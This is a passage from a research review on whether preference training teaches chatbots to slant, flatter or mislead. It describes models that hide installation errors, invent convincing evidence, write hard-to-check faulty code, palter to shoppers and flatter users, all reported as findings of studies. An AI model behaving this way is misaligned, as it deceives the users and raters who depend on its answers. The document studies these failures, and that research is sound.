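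The resulting gap in reward is about 0.12. If slanted answers gained the same advantage in the worked example, their share would rise from 20% to 45% at an inverse temperature of 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of strain as a hypothesis to test and haven't measured it in real raters. The arithmetic applies to any shift that raters share, including one that arises because few of them know that landlords sometimes sell capped flats.

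If each rater slightly favours slanted answers, averaging their ratings won't remove that preference, even if their errors are independent. Correlated errors also reduce how much information the ratings provide. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. A shift of three points would then be hard to tell from chance, so a developer might miss it even when looking for it.

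Majority votes can make a shared error worse. If five independent raters judge each pair and each has a 55% chance of choosing the slanted answer, the majority will choose it 59% of the time. Training on the majority's choice would raise the tilt from 0.20 to 0.38. At an inverse temperature of 10, this would raise the share of slanted answers from 65% to 92%. Training on the individual choices would avoid this increase but would not remove the original tilt.

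The usual quality checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts raters' choices, and a model that has learned the raters' shared error will do well on that test. Even random errors have little effect on accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the choices.

Raters' explanations may not help either. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This shows that a sensible explanation is weak evidence of why a rater chose an answer, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

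More raters would help if the new ones made different errors, for example because they knew more about housing or had different politics. The developer would also have to keep their dissenting ratings.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

A rater who reads the slanted answer about rents does not see the sales figures it leaves out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of problem mathematically. In its model, the rater sees only part of what an AI has done, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best given that belief. The paper proves that standard RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

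Suppose a complete answer is worth 1, an answer that omits important evidence is worth 0, and crisp writing adds 0.1. A rater who thinks there is a 5% chance that a crisp answer omits something important will value it at 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, more than a plain but visibly complete answer. If the crisp answer does omit important evidence, it is worth only 0.1. The rater would prefer the complete answer only if they thought the chance of an omission was above 10%. People may rarely be that suspicious, given that Gehlbach and colleagues' participants who read only half of the arguments felt as adequately informed as those who read all of them.

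The main theorem describes what can go wrong. It compares the behaviour that RLHF favours with the behaviour that is truly best, in cases where neither counts as best by the other's standard. The favoured behaviour must then have at least one of two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation:** it makes the rater overestimate the AI's performance by more on average, and looks better to the rater overall. In one of the paper's examples, an AI installing software hides the error messages.
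- **Overjustification:** it makes the rater underestimate the AI's performance by less, but performs worse in reality. In another example, the AI prints a long log, which its user doesn't want, to prove that the installation worked.

Leaving out the building figures because the answer then looks stronger would be deceptive inflation. Padding a simple answer with sources and caveats because it then looks more thorough would be overjustification. Neither requires an intent to deceive. The same result applies to DPO, which also fits the model to choices that raters make from a partial view.

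The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, one rater with fixed values who chooses according to a Bradley-Terry-type formula, and observations without randomness. Lang and colleagues regard the assumption about how people choose as optimistic. The theorem also compares the favoured behaviour with the best possible behaviour, not with the starting model, so it doesn't show that RLHF makes a model more misleading than it was before. Testing that requires experiments on trained models.

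Lang and colleagues prove that modeling what raters can't see and correcting for it can fail, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of how raters form their beliefs. For example, a chatbot might give the same answer about rents in two cities. In one, the answer leaves out a wave of sales by landlords, and in the other there were no sales to report. Raters see the same text in both cases, so their choices show only how much they value it on average, given how likely they think an omission is, and not how much they would mind the omission if they knew about it.

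In some situations, raters' choices contain enough information to recover what they value. The researchers tried a correction in four simple simulated settings where ordinary RLHF failed. It led to the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. The correction also used the simulated rater's exact beliefs, but a developer would have to estimate what real raters assume about evidence they haven't seen.

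### A penalty that needs a detector

If the reward favours slanted answers by 0.20, a developer could subtract 0.20 from the reward of every slanted answer. Shapira and colleagues propose this kind of correction for sycophancy, with the corrected reward

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. They derive the smallest penalty $\lambda$ that stops training from making sycophancy more common. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the outcome of ordinary RLHF the least, so it should preserve most of the benefits of training. In the worked example, with $A$ marking slant instead of agreement, a penalty of 0.20 keeps the share of slanted answers at 20% under any optimisation pressure.

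$A$ is hard to find. The researchers suggest using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier or reading a signal from the model's internal activations. They cite earlier work in which a penalty based on internal activations reduced sycophancy. But they warn that a model can convey a stance through selective framing, which makes soft endorsement, the kind of slant that raters miss, hard to tell from neutrality. Training against an imperfect detector can also teach a model to exploit the detector's errors.

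Suppose the detector performs like the cautious raters, always flagging the same 40% of slanted answers and 5% of balanced ones. With a large penalty, training almost eliminates the flagged answers, but the 60% of slanted answers the detector misses keep their full advantage. At an inverse temperature of 10, the slanted share still rises to 54%, compared with 65% without a penalty, and a larger penalty would not lower it further.

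A developer may find it easier to create slant than to detect it. To reduce reward models' preference for features like jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite rejected answers to include more of the feature, then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answers. Across five features, this cut the average gap between how often the models and people preferred answers with the feature from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with almost no loss on a general test of quality. However, the models' disagreement with people about sycophantic answers rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

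The same method could produce slanted versions of rejected political answers. It would work best if the slant resembled what the model produces naturally. If the slant were more obvious, the reward model might learn to penalise words like "punishing" and still give high scores to answers that leave out the building figures.

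## Does preference training teach models to mislead the people who rate them?

Several teams have trained models on people's preferences, or on a stand-in for them, and checked whether the models became more misleading. The best-known experiment found a large effect, but other researchers later found serious faults in its code. None of these teams trained a chatbot on real raters' choices between political answers and then measured its slant. Results are therefore more relevant the closer the experiment came to combining ordinary preference training, real people's choices and a measure of slant.

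### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

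The researchers trained models with three rewards. Two were for the reading task and came from reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The third was for programming. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

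People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so a judge reading at an ordinary speed could finish about a fifth of one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

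| Task and reward | Rise in answers judges approved | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Judges' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

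Training barely changed how often the models were right. The paper's headline figures, 24.1% and 18.3%, are the percentage-point increases in the share of wrong answers that judges approved, shown in the first and last rows. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time on a two-option question, which is worse than chance.

In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. They also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is the closest this experiment comes to slant. In the programming task, the trained model wrote denser code that was harder to follow. Its faulty programs could pass every test a judge wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first.

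The researchers also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Faults in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe problems they found when they reran this work to build on it. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument it was scoring, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

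The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. The team used GPT-4o to check whether these extracts contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as insufficient. With so little information, a model could learn to defend a guess but not to answer correctly. In the reruns, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

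The faults in the programming task were milder. The study's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might itself have encouraged the dense programs that judges found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. Reward and accuracy now increased together, and the original effect disappeared.

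The team then shortened the passages again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, although the team had reproduced that decline with the original code. Shortening the passages therefore can't fully explain the decline, and the team didn't test whether changing the model or changing the instructions removed it.

However, this last run doesn't fully address the original claim. Wen and colleagues argued that training makes wrong answers more convincing, which can happen even if accuracy doesn't change. Only human judges could show whether that happened here, and the reruns didn't use any.

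The critics acknowledge this and other limits. They corrected one of the three setups, changed several things at once and had a limited computing budget. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result. They mainly conclude that the published effects are probably much larger than ordinary RLHF would produce.

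Wen and colleagues replied that they had built the flaws into the reward models on purpose. They argued that real raters can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage is a realistic stand-in for them. They also said that many companies still shorten texts in training to save computing power, and that they had never instructed a model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

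The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened passages. A reward model without access to the passage is like a rater who has never heard of landlords selling capped flats, because both have to judge an argument without the evidence it leaves out. The reward model is an extreme case, since even the judges in this experiment could read the passage. The shortened passages are less comparable, because the model in the reading task usually had no better answer to give, while a chatbot that slants an answer about rents will often have the missing figures and could learn to include them if raters rewarded it for doing so.

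The re-examination doesn't contradict the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. But it removes most of the reason to expect the same from ordinary RLHF on a reading task, where a developer would normally let both models see the text. The programming result holds up better, but its reward came from a rule about simple tests, not from anyone's preferences. The remaining evidence supports a narrower finding, that training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate when the reward doesn't reflect the difference. Slant that raters miss fits this description, but the experiment didn't test it.

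### Misleading shoppers with true statements

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying slant in *Machine Bullshit*, which measured paltering before and after RLHF. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for the truth. Their models worked as assistants in an imaginary online shop. The assistant knew the features of three products, but the customer saw only their prices and had to ask about everything else.

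In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Before training, the model named the two machines that had the filter and gave the price of the cheaper one, $302. After training, it recommended a $268 machine as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless. It didn't mention that its product data gave no filter type for that machine.

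A language model judged how often answers contained paltering. After RLHF, paltering increased by 57.8% in the shop, 7.9% across a range of other assistant roles and 4.1% on political prompts. These figures appear to be percentage points. On the political prompts, vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" increased more than paltering, by 9.8%.

Paltering also became more damaging after training. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest suitable one. Answers that paltered were associated with scores 0.49 lower than other answers before training and 0.89 lower after it. No other form of misleading language did as much harm.

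The trained models also made many more false statements. When the product data showed that an item lacked the required feature, one model claimed in 68% of its answers that the item had it, up from 12%. The shop results therefore partly reflect lying, which raters with access to the facts could catch.

The models came from the group's earlier paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025). The feedback used in their RLHF came from a larger language model rather than humans. This model played the customer and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. It compared two conversations before finding out whether the product had the feature, so it did not penalize the assistant for misleading answers. Lang and colleagues' theorem about raters who see only part of the situation suggests that this setup could cause problems.

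The earlier paper did include a test with real people, which is the more worrying part of this work. Two hundred participants shopped with help from one of two assistants. One was trained on ratings a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome.

| Training of the assistant | Rating out of 5 straight after the decision | Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | Purchases people regretted |
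|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought, just as the land sellers trusted a buyer who misled them with true statements until they opened the envelope. A reward model fitted to the ratings people gave before they learned what they had bought would have had almost no basis for scoring the honest assistant higher.

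The remedy is harder to apply to politics. A shopper finds out whether the vacuum cleaner has the filter, but someone who comes to support the rent cap after reading a slanted answer may never learn about the building figures. The closest equivalent would be to show raters what an answer left out before they score it.

The measure of paltering is also rather uncertain. When 1,200 people judged sample answers from the wider set of assistant roles, they barely agreed on which ones paltered (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They saw only the user's question and the answer, not any facts the assistant might have held back. In the earlier experiment by Rogers and colleagues, people who knew the facts classified most palters correctly, so missing information may explain much of the disagreement. The automated judge matched the majority's judgment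 on paltering in 70% of cases.

The 4.1-point rise on political prompts is the closest of these results to a test of whether preference training produces slant, because it compares misleading selection on political questions before and after training. But the rise is small, and the model was trained as a shopping assistant by a simulated customer. A model could also palter equally often in favour of each side, which would be a serious fault but not a systematic slant.

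### When the reward is a change of mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to select replies for persuasiveness instead of raters' approval. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to argue for a given position. The team used 56,283 conversations to fit the reward model, which predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. In later conversations, a model used best-of-N sampling, generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one with the highest score.

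For two open models, this selection increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The gain in persuasion was smaller, at 0.63 points, for models that companies had already trained extensively.

The false claims seem to have been a side effect. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If raters reward answers that persuade them, training could favour long lists of true facts that support one side, and a fact-checker would find no errors in them.

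Persuasion was the intended target of this experiment, and the instructions told each model which side to take, so the experiment can't show slant emerging by itself. Ordinary raters don't score answers by how far their own opinions moved, so the result is better evidence of what a reward for persuasion would do than of what existing rewards do.

One comparison in the paper involves OpenAI's ordinary training of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these differences to changes in post-training, the stage that includes preference training, because they believe the two versions are the same size. But they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and preference data is only one possibility. Both versions were also following instructions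 to persuade.

### When users supply the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

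OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. The testers who noticed something were outnumbered by satisfied users, as dissenting raters are in a majority vote.

In this episode, unlike in the laboratory studies, a company trained a widely used model partly on real people's approval and got a model that told them what they wanted to hear. The episode is weaker evidence than those studies about the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report results for a version trained with every change except the new reward, which would show how much the thumbs ratings mattered.

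It is also evidence about users, who don't follow a developer's instructions as raters usually do. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish the two groups. They accept that models trained on user feedback have misled people in practice, but doubt that this carries over to paid annotators. OpenAI doesn't say what its main reward signal consisted of, but if raters' judgements contributed to it, they may even have been restraining the model.

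The sycophancy was also so blatant that OpenAI recognised the problem within days. A consistent slant in answers about rent control would probably produce fewer complaints, especially from users who agreed with it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the chatbot's or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

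Some of these conversations contained something close to slant. In one pattern, Claude firmly judged people in a user's life, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship. Such answers pass moral judgement on someone when the user may have told only one side of the story.

Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't show that people liked the harmful element, because such conversations were more common on personal subjects like relationships, and people may rate a talk about a break-up more warmly than help with a spreadsheet. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may want to defer to an AI.

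The team then tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm. This test is useful because it examines the reward itself, where unnoticed faults would enter training. But a reward model that sometimes prefers these answers could still score them lower on average, in which case light training would make them less common. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on this reward, so the result shows that the reward model doesn't reliably discourage such answers, but not that training produces more of them.

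### Drafts that overstate the writer's opinion

The best evidence on what people choose comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote short paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's rating, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between that version and their own.

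The writers preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases and edited it in only 23%. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. But when 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, the AI's versions made the writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points). Most writers had said they didn't want an AI to make their politics look more extreme.

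So people often preferred drafts that misrepresented their opinions, at least as readers saw them. But the drafts were compared with how each writer came across in their own words. Some people write more timidly than they think, so a stronger draft could represent them more faithfully. The average shift is also small.

In a second study, some writers saw a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited and chose the AI's versions about as often as writers who saw no warning, with no reliable difference between the groups. A general warning didn't help people resist text from the writing assistants described earlier, either.

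A third study tested the effect of reducing the exaggeration. The researchers fitted reward models to the readers' judgements, generated several drafts for each writer and picked the one expected to best preserve the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of a reward tilt. The writer's own paragraph is the common opponent, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap between the two kinds of draft is

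$$\ln\frac{0.589}{0.411} - \ln\frac{0.488}{0.512} \approx 0.41.$$

This is about twice the tilt in the earlier worked example. The estimate counts ties as losses for the AI and ignores differences between writers, so only its rough size is useful.

The writers may have chosen the exaggerated drafts for other qualities. Readers found the drafts that preserved the writers' position less clear, confident and knowledgeable, and paragraphs that seemed more extreme generally also seemed clearer and more confident. Someone who picks the clearer draft will therefore often pick the more extreme one, and a reward model could learn to reward both clarity and extremity.

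Röttger and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration got into the models this way, through raters who liked confident and well-informed answers. They didn't test this, and had no versions of the three models from before preference training to compare. Their writers were also choosing text to represent themselves, which is a different task from judging a chatbot's answer to a political question.

### How close the evidence comes

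The grades below describe how directly each result supports the claim that ordinary preference training increases slant. Most of the teams were asking a different question, so a low grade doesn't mean the study was poor.

| Evidence | Source of the reward or preferences | What the researchers or company observed | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | People's judgements, through a reward model that couldn't see the passage | More approval of wrong answers after training | Weak |
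| Wen and colleagues, programming | A rule based on two simple tests | More approval of faulty programs after training | Weak |
| Liang and colleagues, political prompts | A simulated customer | Slightly more paltering after training | Moderate |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, reward for persuasion | Changes in people's opinions | More persuasion and fewer accurate claims | Weak, because persuasion was the target |
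| OpenAI, withdrawn update | Users' ratings, among other signals | Much more sycophancy after training | Moderate for sycophancy, weak for slant |
| Sharma and colleagues | Users' ratings and an existing preference model | Approval of some potentially harmful answers | Weak, because no training followed |
| Röttger and colleagues | Writers' choices between drafts | Less preference for drafts that exaggerated less | Moderate for the preference, none for training |

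In the writing study, real people chose text that overstated a political position. *Machine Bullshit* found that a model trained on approval used misleading selection more often, even on subjects outside its training. Together, these findings suggest that preference training could teach models to slant their answers, assuming a reward model would learn the writers' preference and training would amplify it. Shapira and colleagues' tests on sycophancy make that assumption plausible, but nobody has tested the whole process on slant.

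Even if the whole chain holds, the model might not lean toward one party. The drafts in the writing study pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, so a model trained on such choices could give everyone more one-sided answers without moving left or right overall. A consistent political lean would need another source, such as raters who mostly share the same politics or a lean the model had before preference training.

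## How much of models' political lean comes from preference training, and can it become entrenched?

Researchers have studied political lean more than any other kind of slant. Americans of both parties see a left lean in many chatbots' answers, and most chatbots also score left of centre on questionnaires designed for people. Giving raters clearer instructions or recruiting a more balanced pool of them might remove this lean if raters caused it, but would do less if models already lean before any rater sees an answer.

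The lean could come from at least five places. The text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, may argue for one side more often than the other. The example answers that a model usually learns to imitate next, in supervised fine-tuning, may lean. Raters may prefer answers that lean. The reward model may lean regardless of the raters, because developers normally build it from a language model that already has its own associations. A developer's written rules for the model or its raters may favour one side, intentionally or not. The effect of rules is the hardest to judge, because none of the studies of political lean discussed here changed the rules while keeping the rest of training the same.

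### Chat models and base models

One test is to compare a chat model with its base model, which has only been pretrained. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, whose scales run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on economics (left-wing) and −4.2 on social questions (libertarian). The Nolan Test, however, classed most of them as centrist.

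Five base models scored close to the centre, but Rozado calls this result inconclusive because random answers would score about the same. A model that can't follow the questions will look neutral whatever its pretraining text contained, so the result doesn't show that the lean comes from later training. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. The software that sorted the base models' responses agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time.

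Questionnaires are also a poor guide to what chat models write. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model respond to the Political Compass's 62 propositions in two ways, by choosing an option and by writing freely, for example in a blog post. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing an option but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral's model did the same on 23. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic score were from left to right. Slightly rewording the multiple-choice question could also move a model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

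All of these reversals went from agreeing to disagreeing, so some of them may reflect a habit of rejecting bold propositions more than a change of politics. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart however the team worded the multiple-choice question. Rozado defends questionnaires on similar grounds, noting that the direction of the lean stays much the same across models, tests and repeats. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the size of the lean than on its direction. These tests also measure only the positions a model states openly, so they don't show which figures it would leave out of an answer about rents.

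### Following the lean through training

A more direct approach is to examine a model's training data from each stage, which is possible only if the developer publishes it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo 3, an open model, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They used language models to classify documents from each stage as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

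| OLMo 3 training data | Documents with a political lean | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining text | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining text | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| Supervised examples | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preference data | 2.3% | 4.5 |

The team also compared the positions in the data with the model's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, though its answers were less consistent. Its positions correlated at about 0.9 with those in its pretraining text, and the later stages raised the correlation only slightly. The separate pretraining datasets of two other models also leaned left.

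This is good evidence that the lean can exist before any rater is involved. But when the data lean the same way at every stage, correlations can't show how much each stage contributed. The figure for preference data is especially hard to interpret, because DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. If both answers in a pair lean left, they raise the count of left-leaning documents without pushing the model further left.

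The later stages of training seem to matter more for international politics. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described conflicts between two countries to seven pairs of base and chat models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven pairs, the chat model shifted toward the side associated with its developer's country or region. The largest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which went from almost neutral on China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1.

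Despite the paper's title, the study can't isolate the effect of raters, because it compares models only before and after all the later training. Supervised examples or a company's rules could have produced the same shifts. With seven pairs, the direction of the shifts could also be due to chance (p = 0.125), though a test that accounts for their size gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice test didn't reveal.

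Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the later stages in *Value Drifts*. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on supervised examples and then on preference data, checking throughout whether the models' answers were supportive, opposed or neutral on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised training had large effects that appeared early and depended on the examples. In the WildChat dataset, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, and one Llama model trained on it became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration. In the Alpaca dataset, 67% were supportive, and the same base model became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer instead.

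Preference training on two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, so the models could learn little about politics from them. They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs shifted the models' positions much more, especially in a direction supervised training had already set. The usual reinforcement learning method still barely shifted them unless the researchers reduced the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

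The paper calls the changes from the popular datasets minimal, but some of its figures look larger than that. The researchers tried three methods of preference training with the UltraFeedback dataset and reported results for abortion, immigration and climate change. Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of method and topic, by 5 to 24 percentage points. In seven combinations, the models mainly became more supportive. In the other two, which used a method called DPO, they became more opposed on immigration and climate change. So preference training made the answers more one-sided, but not consistently in the same direction. An AI judge supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so human raters didn't cause these shifts.

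Two studies of bias more generally also suggest that pretraining sets the pattern and later training builds on it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of different base models and found that their cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, depended mostly on pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the overall bias in OLMo 3 rose from 35.8% after supervised training to 46.2% after DPO, then to 51.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't use raters' preferences. If political lean behaves the same way, a lean that grows late in training doesn't necessarily come from raters' preferences.

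### Reward models with a lean of their own

A reward model can lean politically even if raters' choices contain little politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of short statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

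The team then trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, without using raters' preferences. The four training datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tend to attract false answers, and very obvious facts. Training three sizes of Pythia, a base model, on each dataset produced 12 reward models. Eleven of them scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

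The researchers checked whether some of the "facts" were political, which would be the simplest explanation for the lean. They searched the datasets for political keywords and reviewed the matches by hand, then had GPT-3.5 check 1,000 examples from each dataset. They found political content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change, and removed it before training. They also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, such as fewer negations. A simple model limited to three words at a time learned a similar lean from the obvious facts, which language models had written, but not from the other three datasets.

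Fulay and colleagues don't determine the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements in their test and may have made better cases for the left, which could have skewed the results. On climate change, a reward model may also score the left-leaning statement higher because it is closer to the scientific consensus, which would reflect accuracy rather than slant. That explanation works less well for labour unions, where the reward models also scored left-leaning statements higher, and it doesn't explain why they scored right-leaning statements higher on taxes.

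The experiment shows that a reward model can lean politically even if its raters don't, though raters may still contribute to the lean. The three reward models trained on ordinary preferences also leaned, but they differ from the Pythia models in too many ways for a comparison to show how much of their lean came from raters.

The lean may have come from Pythia itself. Ceron and colleagues found about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its pretraining text, the highest ratio among the pretraining datasets they examined. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models can inherit values this way. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as what is the greatest thing ever, and compared how the models scored different one-word answers. Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked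 words about relationships, such as "love", relatively high, while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual goals, such as "success". The base models differed in the same way before any preference training.

To isolate the cause, the team trained reward models built on Gemma and Llama on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With about 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset, the gap largely disappeared, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after the same amount of training data.

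Raters can't explain these gaps, because the reward models learned from the same choices. However, the study measured attitudes to relationships and achievement, not left-right politics. Comparing base models would also miss any political lean that Gemma and Llama share, which their reward models could both inherit. And 100,000 comparisons may contain very little about politics, since only 2.3% of OLMo 3's preference data had a political lean.

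*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions reward models match. It converted seven reward models' scores for survey answers into percentages and compared these with how 60 groups of Americans answered 493 questions. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the ranking of groups from closest to furthest match was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models' opinions were closest to those of less formally educated people from the American South. Instructing a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely improved the match.

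That isn't the group one would expect from a simple left lean. The method may be part of the reason, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally will match whichever group is most divided, whatever its politics. The reward models' rankings could be similar because their raters had similar opinions or because their base models were trained on similar text. Elle didn't vary one while holding the other fixed, so the similar rankings don't single out raters as the cause.

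These studies suggest that preference training could strengthen a lean that no rater expressed. If raters choose mostly on style, their choices give the reward model little information about how to score political answers, so its scores depend on associations from pretraining. Optimising for those scores would then reinforce the lean the chatbot already learned from its pretraining text, though by how much is unknown. On current evidence, pretraining text and supervised examples probably determine most of the lean's direction, and preference training is more likely to strengthen an existing lean than to create one. Raters with strong and similar politics could change that if they often chose between answers that took opposite sides.

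### Could the lean become entrenched?

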